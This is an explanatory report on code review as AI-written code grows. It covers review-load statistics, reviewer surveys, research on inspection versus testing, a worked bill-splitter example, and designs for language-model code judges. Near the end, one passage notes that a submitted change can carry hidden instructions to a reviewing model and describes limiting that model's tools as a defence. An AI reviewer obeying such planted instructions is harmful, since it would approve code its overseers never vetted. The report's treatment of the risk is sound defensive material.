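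In April 2026, active developers at the company opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. AI may not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, adjusted for company-wide changes each month, and estimated that the tools raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Reviewers had to handle all the extra changes, whatever the cause. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

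If reviewers had kept reviewing every change without working longer, they could have spent only about half as long on each one (1.5 / 3.1 ≈ 0.48). Instead, the company let more changes through without human review. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI review approve some changes automatically.

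A smaller share of the remaining human reviews included comments. The share of all changes that drew a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved silently stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. A reviewer who approves silently may have read the change carefully and found nothing to say.

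The doubled load counts all changes, including those that no person reviewed. If the 89% also holds for early 2025, the number of human-reviewed changes per reviewer grew by a factor of about

(3.1 × 0.68 / 0.89) / 1.5 ≈ 1.6

and the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

This was one company with an unusually strong push towards AI, but reviewers elsewhere also seem to be writing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured reviews in the repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of changes with no detectable AI use still had a review by someone other than the author, as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others.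 An organisation that tracked only whether each change had a review would have missed most of this decline. The measure is imperfect because it also falls when changes contain more routine code that needs no comment.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members, which is the opposite of the pattern for changes people wrote without AI.

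### What a flat revert rate shows about quality

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly even as human review declined. They call the merge rate essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality here because the company had changed its approval process.

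Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. If weaker review had let through many changes that broke the product immediately, engineers would probably have reverted them, raising the revert rate. He and colleagues therefore treat the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The figures do not rule out a slower decline.

One reason for caution is that the revert rate is a fraction whose denominator was growing quickly. By their estimate, the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while the number of all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. The rate therefore became

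1.4 / 1.8 ≈ 0.78

of its earlier value. It fell by about 22% while each developer's reverts increased by 40%. That is an improvement for someone who counts failures per change, but not for a customer who counts failures per month.

A revert also depends on someone noticing the fault, tracing it to a particular change, and deciding to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose the company had merged the bill splitter that loses a cent. Customers might not complain for months, and by then other code would rely on the function, so a programmer would probably fix it instead of reverting the change. The fault would then not add to the revert count, and neither would code that was correct but very hard to read.

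Bug fixes might reveal some of these faults. Pull requests for bug fixes rose 2.6 times per developer, faster than the 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the data did not show whether they repaired old faults or new ones. He and colleagues also found that in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This check would miss faults that took longer to appear and fixes that a colleague made.

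Even if quality held steady, the reason is unclear. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared may have prevented few reverts. The next section covers what reviewers catch.

### What reviewers report

The company's logs show that people commented on a smaller share of changes, but not why. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code.

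The researchers emailed 28,130 people in July and August 2026 and used 2,590 responses, a response rate of 9%, or 6% without the partly completed surveys. Overloaded reviewers may have been too busy to answer, or more eager to complain, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The questions about what had changed since AI-assisted coding went to much smaller groups, and each comparison in this table is based on 242 to 317 answers.

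| Reviewer's experience | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
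| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

The increases in the first five rows are statistically significant. Testing did not clearly change, and descriptions improved. These results rely on people's recollections of how review used to be, and nobody checked whether the code contained more subtle errors. The results do fit the measured decline in comments at other organisations.

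One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone views mail. Reviewers missed this subtle error, and the team noticed it only after merging the change. Such a change takes a lot of work to judge because the reviewer has to understand code that the change does not touch.

AI can also make it harder for reviewers to rely on an author's record. They used to read less closely when they knew the author usually wrote working code. One interviewee said every pull request now needs the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code", because a reviewer can't tell how closely the author checked the code. If the author can't explain the change, the reviewer has to work out its purpose as well as check it.

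Overall, 56% of respondents said keeping up had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Newman and colleagues tested several measures of how much respondents used or encountered AI review, and none was linked to less difficulty keeping up. Respondents who had used it themselves reported slightly more difficulty. People with the longest queues have the most reason to try AI review, so this doesn't show that it is useless. Most respondents thought it had made their own reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

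AI review also gives people new comments to judge. Among respondents who described how they handled AI-generated comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. And 28% said that, at least half the time, AI feedback was difficult or time-consuming to verify.

### What reviewers found helpful

Newman and colleagues also asked which practices, apart from AI review itself, had helped most. Respondents could choose two.

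| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent and decisions behind a change | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
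| The project blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| The organisation assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

Practices that few people had tried had less chance of being chosen, so the ranking partly reflects how common each one is. The results are also opinions about what helped, because the study did not measure whether any practice made reviews faster or more accurate.

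If the author reviews a change first, sometimes with an AI tool, they can remove simple mistakes before a colleague sees it, which leaves fewer verdicts for the colleague to give. This moves some of the work to the author, who should know the code better, although several interviewees complained of authors who had not read what they submitted. Each verdict is also easier when the author states what the code is meant to do. For the bill splitter, if the author wrote that the first person listed should pay the leftover cent, the reviewer would not have to guess whether the order was deliberate.

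Documenting a verdict can keep a team from having to repeat it, much as a test does. One interviewee blocked a pull request and received a very similar one a month later, because the AI that wrote the code had no record of the earlier decision. But another interviewee found that agents sometimes followed recorded decisions more strictly than the team had intended, which created extra work.

Of the reviewers who answered, 57% had also become more selective about what they examined within a change, and 34% had set aside more time for review. The two approaches tied in Newman and colleagues' ranking of how helpful respondents found them. But being selective saves time by leaving parts of a change unexamined, so its effect on quality depends on which parts the reviewer skips.

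## Reviewing a change by reading it

How much a reviewer misses by skipping part of a change depends on what a careful reading would have found there. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied what careful reading finds, although the reviews they studied at first were much more formal than most reviews today.

### From formal inspection to lighter review

In 1976 Michael Fagan introduced code inspection, in which a group goes through the code line by line in long meetings. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, describe how companies such as Microsoft moved to a lighter form of review. Zhang (2025), in course slides about their paper, lists the six stages of inspection: someone plans the review and assigns roles, the author presents the code, the reviewers study it alone with checklists, everyone meets to discuss it, the author fixes the problems,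 and a final review confirms the fixes.

In the lighter form, the author uploads the change to a review tool, and reviewers comment on particular lines when they have time. This avoids the delays of arranging meetings, which wasted 20% of the time an inspection took, by one estimate that Bacchelli and Bird cite. The meetings may not have helped much. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) cites several studies in which meetings did not help people find more defects, and one in which they did.

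The drawback is that reviewers can approve a change without preparing, using a checklist or discussing it. Beller and colleagues looked at more than 30 mature open-source projects that claimed to review every change, and found only two that did.

### A review of the bill splitter

Suppose the author of the bill splitter submits this repair with the previous section's test in which the first people listed pay the leftover cents.

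```python
def split_evenly(total, n):
    x = [total // n] * n
    for i in range(total % n):
        x[i] += 1
    return x
```

The percent sign gives the remainder of the division. The loop adds one cent to that many shares, starting with the first, and the test passes.

The reviewer first works out what the change is meant to do by comparing the author's description with the original request and with the product owner's decision about the extra cent. If the product owner had chosen the last person on the list, the test would pass even though both it and the code were wrong. Tests rarely catch a misunderstanding when the person who misunderstood wrote them. Bacchelli and Bird found that understanding the change and its context was the key part of reviewing, and that the tools of the time met few of reviewers' needs for understanding.

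The reviewer reads the tests along with the code. The test covers only positive bills, of 1000, 1001 and 2 cents, so the reviewer works through a refund of −1000 cents for 3 people. Python's integer division rounds down, so −1000 // 3 is −334 with a remainder of 2, and the function returns −333, −333, −334. These shares add up to the refund, and no two differ by more than a cent. But the first person paid 334 cents of the original bill and gets back 333, while the third paid 333 and gets back 334.

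Adding −1000 to the test's list of bills would not reveal the problem, because the test calculates its expected answer with the same division and remainder as the code and would get the same three numbers. The reviewer can see this only by reading the test. Reading also shows that `x` is a poor name for a list of shares.

**Follow the effects outside the edited lines.** The reviewer searches the project for other code that calls the function and finds this line on the payment screen:

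```python
message = f"Each person pays {split_evenly(total, n)[0]} cents"
```

The `[0]` picks the first share. That was safe while all the shares were equal, but for a bill of 1000 cents the screen will now show each of the three diners a share of 334 cents. If the screen's only test uses 900 cents, that test still passes. A test with 1000 cents would fail, but someone has to find the line before they can think of writing that test.

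The reviewer asks whether a refund should reverse the original split and gives the −1000 example so the author can check it quickly. The reviewer also points out the payment screen in a second comment and suggests renaming `x` to `shares` in a third. The reviewer marks the first two comments as reasons not to merge yet and the third as optional.

**See the revision.** The product owner confirms that refunds should reverse the split. The author renames the list, makes the screen show each person's own share, and adds two lines at the start of the function:

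```python
    if total < 0:
        return [-share for share in split_evenly(-total, n)]
```

The author also adds a test with the expected values −334, −333 and −333 written out, so they no longer depend on the function's own arithmetic. The reviewer should read the whole revision, not only the answers to the comments. In the two projects that Beller and colleagues studied, 10% to 22% of the edits during review did not come from any recorded comment. Developers on one of the projects said authors made nearly all of these edits on their own initiative.

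The reviewer then decides whether to approve the change or start another round. Authors don't have to accept every comment. They acted on more than 90% in one of the two projects and 65% in the other. The final decision isn't fully predictable either, since the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their own projects had once merged.

### What reviews find

Two of the three comments on the bill splitter concerned its behaviour, but most of the problems people find in real reviews concern how easy the code is to understand and change. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 defects from nine reviews at a company and 371 from 23 reviews by students. They called a defect functional if it could make the program fail when it ran, and an evolvability defect if it made the code harder to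 understand or change, more prone to error, or less compliant with standards.

About 75% of the findings were evolvability defects. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students. When Mäntylä could not classify a defect and could not ask the code's author, he counted it as functional, so the classification probably does not exaggerate the evolvability share.

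Beller and colleagues classified edits rather than reviewers' comments, because an author may not fix every problem a reviewer raises. They compared code before and after review in ConQAT, a tool for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. For ConQAT, they used both a random sample of tasks and the 100 most recent ones.

| Reviews | Items classified | Share that did not affect behaviour |
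|---|---|---|
| Company | 388 defects | 77% |
| Students | 371 defects | 85% |
| ConQAT, random sample | 892 edits | 81% |
| ConQAT, most recent tasks | 361 edits | about 75% |
| GROMACS | 216 edits | 69% |

The similarity is surprising because the projects used different languages and review procedures. At the company, 55% of the evolvability defects were structural, such as a function in the wrong module or a branch that never ran. About a third were in names, comments and other documentation, and roughly 10% were layout problems, most of which a formatting tool can fix. In the open-source projects, edits to code comments were the most common type.

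These defects can slow down later work on the code even though users never see them. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same thing but differed in structure. Programmers took 28% longer to add functions to the system with the worse structure and 36% longer to fix its errors. Review is therefore likely to be worth more for code that people will keep changing for years than for a script they will use once.

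Developers seem to expect code review to find defects more often than it does. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 people as they reviewed code, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top reason people gave for reviewing, but only a small proportion of the comments were about defects, and those mostly concerned small logic errors. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code through the team and led to better solutions, which a count of defects doesn't measure.

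### Why 25% is not the share of bugs that review catches

It would be easy to read the 75:25 split as meaning that review catches a quarter of all bugs. The split describes only what reviewers found. Suppose the code contains B bugs and M maintainability problems, and reviewers find a fraction b of the bugs and a fraction m of the other problems. Then bugs make up this share of the findings:

bB / (bB + mM)

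If reviewers find 4 bugs and 12 maintainability problems, bugs make up 25% of their findings, whether they caught 80% of the 5 bugs in the code or 10% of 40.

The share of findings that are functional defects also depends on what happened before the review. The company's developers had tried out their features and the students had run automated tests, so both had already removed some bugs. Mäntylä and Lassenius compared their results with six older data sets. Functional defects made up more of the findings in one of these, and they thought the likely reason was that the code had passed only a basic set of acceptance tests.

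They also cite an estimate by Barry Boehm and Victor Basili that reviews catch 60% of product defects. The share of defects caught is a relevant measure, but it depends heavily on what counts as a defect and who is reviewing. In the experiments below, where the researchers knew the defects in advance, people caught a much smaller share.

### Reading compared with testing

*What do we know about defect detection methods* (Runeson, Andersson and colleagues, 2006) compared inspection with testing across 12 studies, ten of them experiments. The results were somewhat inconclusive. The paper recommended inspection for requirements and designs, and testing for code, but added that the methods find different types of defects and may complement each other.

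Experiments can also contradict one another. Runeson, Stefik and Andrews (2014), in *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments*, analysed three experiments in which students looked for faults in programs of 190 to 254 lines, each with nine known faults. Every student tested one program and read another. The table gives the averages.

| Experiment | Students | Faults found by testing | Faults found by reading | Time testing | Time reading |
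|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 30 | 3.27 | 2.43 | 115 min | 105 min |
| 2005 | 14 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 152 min | 93 min |
| 2008 | 22 | 0.82 | 2.46 | 117 min | 115 min |

In the first experiment, testing found significantly more faults than reading. In the second, the two methods found about the same number, but testing took the students so much longer that reading found more faults per hour. The result changed even though the same researchers ran both experiments at the same university with the same materials. In the third, reading found significantly more faults. That experiment used different programs, planted faults, a strict time limit and a more informal way of reading, any of which might explain the reversal. Runeson and his co-authors concluded that the field was far from being able to recommend one method over the other.

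Reading was consistent, finding between 27% and 33% of the faults each time, but it also produced false alarms. Across both methods, students reported non-existent defects in the same order of magnitude as real ones, mostly as vague guesses. They had nothing to lose by guessing, whereas a reviewer who guesses wastes the author's time and may reject good code.

*Detection or isolation of defects?* (Runeson and Andrews, 2003) also reports the first experiment. Students located the cause of 2.20 of the 2.43 faults they found by reading (91%), compared with 2.63 of the 3.27 they found by testing (80%). This makes sense because a reader is already looking at the faulty line, while a tester sees a wrong output and has to search for the cause.

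The two methods also found different faults, which is the main argument for using both. Pairing an average reader with an average tester would uncover at least 3.27 of the nine faults, if the reader added nothing, and at most

2.43 + 3.27 = 5.70

if they never found the same one. That is between 36% and 63%. How much of this range people can gain in practice is uncertain. The 2014 paper also mentions an experiment by Laitenberger that combined inspection with testing and found only a limited benefit.

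The important number for someone reviewing a change that has already passed its tests is the share of remaining faults that reading finds. These three experiments didn't measure it, because no student read a program after testing it.

### Review and later defects

Another way to judge review is to see whether carefully reviewed code has fewer defects after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, did this for four releases from three open-source projects (Qt, VTK and ITK). They divided each release into components (directories of files) and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

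| Release | Components with every change reviewed | Share with later defects | Other components | Share with later defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 1,201 | 18% | 138 | 23% |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 1,175 | 11% | 162 | 35% |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 8 | 13% | 162 | 9% |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 125 | 16% | 93 | 4% |

Components whose changes were all reviewed tended to have fewer defects in Qt but more in ITK. The components also differed in other ways, such as how often people changed them, so the ITK result doesn't show that review causes defects. McIntosh and colleagues therefore used regression, a statistical method, to adjust for differences such as size and earlier defects. After adjustment, components with more reviewed changes tended to have fewer defects, but the association was statistically significant in only two of the four releases.

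They also studied participation in reviews, using only components where every change had been reviewed. VTK had too few of these to include. In the other three releases, components with more undiscussed changes had significantly more defects. The largest estimate was for Qt 5.0.0, where a component would have five additional defects if at least 84% of its changes were approved only by their own authors.

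These findings are all correlations, and they have not replicated well. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis on the same Qt data and on data from Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed greatly depending on which other variables they included. Statistical models without any review measures fitted the data as well or better.

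They then used a method that maps how all the measures relate to one another, and found no direct link between review and later defects. Files with many past defects tended to have both more undiscussed changes and more later defects. A manager who saw only that files with more undiscussed changes had more later defects might require a comment on every review, which would not fix the files' underlying problems. The findings don't show that review is useless, because the number of comments is a crude measure of how carefully someone read the code.

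### Size, expertise and checklists

Larger changes get more edits during review. In a regression on 973 ConQAT tasks, Beller and colleagues found that each additional changed file was associated with about 5% more edits. Tasks that added new functions had nearly four times as many edits as bug fixes, after adjusting for size and other factors. But larger changes also have more problems to find, so we can't tell from these results whether reviewers caught a larger or smaller share of them.

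Time is a likely constraint. McIntosh and colleagues cite earlier research that linked reviewing more than 200 lines an hour with lower software quality. The median change at the company in the previous section has grown from 35 lines to 61, so reviewing it at 200 lines an hour would now take about 18 minutes instead of about 10.

Splitting a large change into parts with separate purposes should make each part easier to follow, but it is not always practical. The ConQAT tasks with the most edits had often begun as several small tasks, which developers combined partly because the tasks altered the same files.

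The evidence is mixed on how much a reviewer's expertise matters. Beller and colleagues cite one researcher who found that reviewers differ starkly in their ability to find defects, and others who consider individual expertise the most important factor. Yet in ConQAT, the number of edits did not depend significantly on who reviewed the task. The project had only five active reviewers, and some of its developers had worked together for more than eight years, so they may have come to share the same standards. Similar numbers of edits could also hide differences in their importance.

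Experience probably matters more for finding some problems than others. Anyone who reads a function can see an unused variable, but a reviewer can suggest using an existing function from the project only if they know it exists. In Mäntylä and Lassenius's study, the company reviewers more often proposed moving code to another part of the system, while the students tended to point out details such as unnecessary variables. The company's software was also much larger, so it had more misplaced code to find.

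A checklist could help a less experienced reviewer remember what to look for. An item about negative amounts would have prompted a reviewer of the bill splitter to ask about refunds. But people don't necessarily use checklists. The company had one with 90 items, and some employees had never heard of it. Among the students, 60% said they had used a 34-item list, but the study did not compare their results with those of the other students.

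Some researchers have tried giving reviewers more specific instructions, such as looking for one class of defect. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) describes the results as mixed. The original study of this approach found it significantly more useful than a checklist for reviewing requirements documents, and several replications found the same, but two others contradicted it. It is also unclear how well these results apply to code.

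### Reading the tests first

Spadini and colleagues ran an experiment on whether reviewers should read the tests before or after the code. The argument for reading the tests first is that good tests show what a change is supposed to do. The 92 participants, most of them professional developers, completed 154 reviews of two changes to a small open-source game. Together, the changes contained nine bugs and five maintainability issues, nearly all planted by the researchers. Some participants saw the tests first and others saw the production code (the code that users run) first, but both groups could switch between the two. A third group saw only the production code.

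| What participants saw | Bugs found in the code | Maintainability issues found in the code | Bugs found in the tests | Maintainability issues found in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% | 18% |
| Code first | 33% | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Code only | 28% | 18% | – | – |

People who started with the tests found more than twice the share of test bugs, but fewer than half as many maintainability issues in the code. Both differences were statistically significant, while those in code bugs, test maintainability issues and time were not. People seem to read whatever comes first more carefully.

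Whether a reviewer should read the tests or the code first therefore depends on where a mistake would do more harm. A reviewer who started with the bill splitter's test would be more likely to notice that it repeats the function's arithmetic, which matters if the team will rely on the test for years. If the tests are already sound and the code is hard to follow, starting with the code makes more sense.

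In a separate survey of 103 developers, 18% said they always or almost always started a review with the tests, and 40% said they never or almost never did. Some considered the tests less important, or too badly written to learn anything from. Others followed the order in which their review tool listed the files, which was usually alphabetical.

Reviewers in all three groups missed at least two-thirds of the bugs, about the same share as the students in the inspection experiments. The conditions were hard, since none of the reviewers knew the project and the average review took about six or seven minutes. But they knew to look for bugs, and the code contained more of them than usual. In everyday work, a reviewer may approve dozens of sound changes before seeing a faulty one.

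### Reviews that involve AI

Nearly all of this research predates AI coding tools. More recent studies examine reviews in which a model wrote the code or some of the comments. The following two are observational, so they can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between the changes.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over human-written code. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI agents. The adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones.

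The low adoption rate could mean that most of the AI suggestions were poor, but developers may also dismiss an automated suggestion more readily than a colleague's. Either way, someone had to read five or six suggestions for each one used. The agents' comments also covered a narrower range of topics. More than 95% concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked questions to understand the change, discussed testing and passed on knowledge.

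*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) gives some idea of what to look for in AI-written code. It compares over 500,000 Python and Java samples written by people, ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive than the human code, but it had more unused elements, leftover debugging code and high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human code had more maintainability problems. Newer models may make different mistakes.

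If the pattern still holds, a reviewer should not read AI-written code less carefully because it looks tidy. If a model left the bill splitter with a debugging line that logged each diner's name and debt, a person reading the function would probably notice the line and ask the author to remove it.

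## Setting up a language model as a judge of code

A language model can also look for leftover debugging lines, along with most other things a human reviewer looks for. How useful its verdict is depends on what it receives, what it is asked, and what form the answer must take. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, reviewed 42 studies that used models to judge software work, 27 of which judged generated code. Their general definition, with J standing for the judge, is

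J(T, C, X, R) → (Y, E, F)

The judge receives the code, the criteria, sometimes a reference solution, and the type of evaluation, which can cover one version alone, two versions or a longer list. It returns a result and, if asked, an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

In the simplest setup for the bill splitter, a program puts the original request, the change and a question such as "Does this change meet the request?" into one prompt. The model answers in a fixed format, from which the program reads the verdict. The order of the answer matters because a model writes from beginning to end, so a reason that comes after the verdict cannot have influenced it. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, describe a model at Vercel, a web-hosting company, that must first quote lines from the change, then explain them, and only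 then choose a label. For the original bill splitter, an answer in that order might be:

```json
{
  "evidence": "return [total // n] * n",
  "reason": "1000 cents among 3 people gives shares that add up to 999",
  "verdict": "reject"
}
```

### One version or several

Someone who must accept or reject a change needs a verdict on that version alone, which a comparison of two versions does not provide. If one bill-splitting function loses a cent and the other charges all three people 334 cents, a judge that must choose the better one will choose a faulty function.

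Comparing attempts makes more sense than scoring them when there are several and only their order matters, because the judge doesn't need a fixed standard for what counts as 7 out of 10. For N attempts, judging each one separately takes N model calls, comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2, and showing the judge the whole list takes one. With 16 attempts, these methods take 16, 120 and 1 calls, respectively.

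In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) chose to have the model judge the candidates together in one list. They found pairwise comparison too expensive even in small experiments, and noted that scoring each candidate separately with a general-purpose model tends to require several criteria and repeated calls.

### A score, a yes or no, or a rubric

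A yes-or-no verdict is easy to act on but doesn't tell the author what to fix. A score can give credit for partial success, but someone has to choose the passing score. With a rubric, the judge answers yes or no on each of several criteria, and a program combines the answers. Before the product owner decided who pays the extra cents, a rubric for the bill splitter could have looked like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Who can settle it |
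|---|---|---|
| The shares add up to the bill | 3 | The judge, from the function |
| No two shares differ by more than one cent | 3 | The judge, from the function |
| Every screen that uses the shares shows each person their own | 3 | The judge, if it can search the project |
| The change leaves unrelated code and existing tests alone | 2 | The judge, from the list of edits |
| Variable names describe what they hold | 1 | The judge, from the function |
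| The right person pays the leftover cents | none yet | The product owner |

If the judge received the last item as written, it would have to make up a rule. Once the owner decides that the first people listed pay the leftover cents, that rule replaces the item, and the judge can check the code against it.

The weights follow Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, where 3 marks a must-have, 2 an important item and 1 a nice-to-have. If sᵢ is 1 when the code meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight, the score is

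S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The author's first repair fails the criteria on screens and names, so it scores 8/12, or 0.67, on the five weighted criteria. An empty change, which leaves the function that loses cents as it was, fails only the first criterion and scores 9/12, or 0.75. The empty change scores higher because a change can meet some of the criteria just by doing no harm. One remedy is to reject any change that fails a must-have, as FrontierCode does with its blockers. This rule would reject both the first repair and the empty change.

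Writing a rubric by hand takes time, so Raghavendra and colleagues had an AI agent explore the repository and write one. The rubric covers which files the change touches, whether it meets the request, whether it avoids collateral damage such as weakened tests, and how the code should behave when it runs. A second model then judges each change against the rubric without running the code. The rubric gives this judge some information about code it can't see. For the bill splitter, the agent could find the payment screen and write a criterion requiring it to stop showing everyone the first share. A judge that saw only the edited lines could then tell that the first repair had not touched the screen.

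Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted this method to measure how fully a change meets its requirements. They told the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution could satisfy, and they hid the weights from the judge so that the weights could not influence its answers. The target number of criteria was

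N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))

where L is the number of changed lines in the known solution. A 7-line solution gives about 9 criteria and a 120-line solution gives 18. New work has no known solution, so it would need a different rule.

The median cost was 25 cents to write a rubric and half a cent to judge one change with it, so scoring 16 attempts at one task would cost about 33 cents. All the attempts need the same rubric, because a change's score moved by about 0.11 on average when Gerek and colleagues generated new rubrics for the same tasks.

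Raghavendra and colleagues also compared rubrics with other designs. Two small models each made 16 attempts at every one of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and each design picked one attempt per problem. The table gives the share of chosen attempts that passed the benchmark's tests.

| How the attempt was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
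| Judge scores the change directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Judge rates similarity to an agent's own solution | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| A passing attempt whenever there is one | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric's lead over direct scoring is about 20 problems out of 500. Some of that lead may come from knowledge of the repository, because the direct judge saw only the problem and the change.

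### With or without a reference solution

A reference solution gives the judge something definite to compare the code with. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reference solutions to judge whether AI agents could reproduce language-model research. The benchmark has 28 tasks from 23 papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper and its code with one or more functions removed, and has to write the missing code.

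Yan and colleagues run about three test cases per task and also show a model judge the agent's function next to the original. The judge chooses one of three verdicts: the logic is wrong, the logic is right but the code carries it out incorrectly, or everything is correct. The first two verdicts distinguish an agent that misunderstood the paper from one that understood it but mishandled, say, an empty input, a difference that a failed test doesn't reveal. The judge can also flag code that passes the tests, which is useful when there are so few of them.

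Giving the judge a reference solution works best when a source such as a paper specifies the method. When many solutions are valid, a reference can lead the judge to reject good work, much as an over-strict test does.

Gerek and colleagues describe a case from Django, a Python framework for websites. A user reported that an out-of-range year caused a crash. The merged fix returned the text "0-0-0", and the tests required that output, although the user had not mentioned it. Thirteen of 15 AI systems instead sent the error to Django's existing handler for malformed dates, and none of the 15 passed. A judge that required a match with the merged fix would have rejected these solutions too.

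The prompt can reduce this risk. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives a model that audits grading the merged fix and the tests, but not the test results or other judges' verdicts. The model is instructed to accept a change that fixes the issue as described, even if the change would fail the tests over an unstated detail such as the wording of an error message. In that case, it must also report that the tests are too specific.

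### From the text alone or by running the code

Judging code without running it avoids installing each project and its dependencies, but the judge can miss faults that running the code would expose at once. In one case from Gerek and colleagues, a change to the astronomy library Astropy contained a malformed line that caused an error as soon as Python loaded the file. The judge still gave the change 0.943 out of 1. An automatic syntax check would have caught this without running the code, so it makes sense to run one before the judge.

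A judge that can run commands can search the project for every use of the bill splitter, try 1000 cents and 3 people, and write a test for a refund. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the repository and could run code. People assessed its reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. The model was given both abilities together, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from running code.

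A model does not always judge code better by writing tests than by reading it. In the comparison by Raghavendra and colleagues, selecting attempts with agent-written tests yielded fewer passing ones than selecting with rubrics. The tests have to run in the project and fail on the wrong attempts without failing on the right ones.

Some checks combine running code with a model's judgment. *SWE Atlas* (2026) grades tests that agents write for existing code. It runs them on the working code, where they should pass, and again after replacing the relevant code with a stub that does nothing, when they should fail. A model judge also applies a rubric. Only the rubric items on whether the tests cover every gap count towards passing, while items on conventions, such as where the tests belong, are for information.

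One reason not to let a reviewing model run code, open files or contact other systems is that a code change can contain hidden instructions to the model. Vercel's model can do none of these things, so a successful attack could at worst get one change approved.

### One judge or several

Several judges can each look for something different. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a system with up to seven reviewers, including ones for security, performance and documentation. A coordinating model merges duplicate findings, drops weak ones and reads the source code when it needs to verify one. Cloudflare had first given one model the whole change and a general prompt, but that produced many vague suggestions, including advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

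Each of Cloudflare's reviewers now gets a list of what to ignore as well as what to report. The security reviewer, for example, must ignore risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Changes of ten lines or fewer usually go to only one reviewer and the coordinator, unless they touch security-sensitive files.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar product, in which several agents search for bugs in parallel and a further step checks their findings against the code's behaviour to remove false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25, thousands of times as much as applying a finished rubric. That price could be worthwhile for a change to a payment system but hard to justify for a spelling correction.

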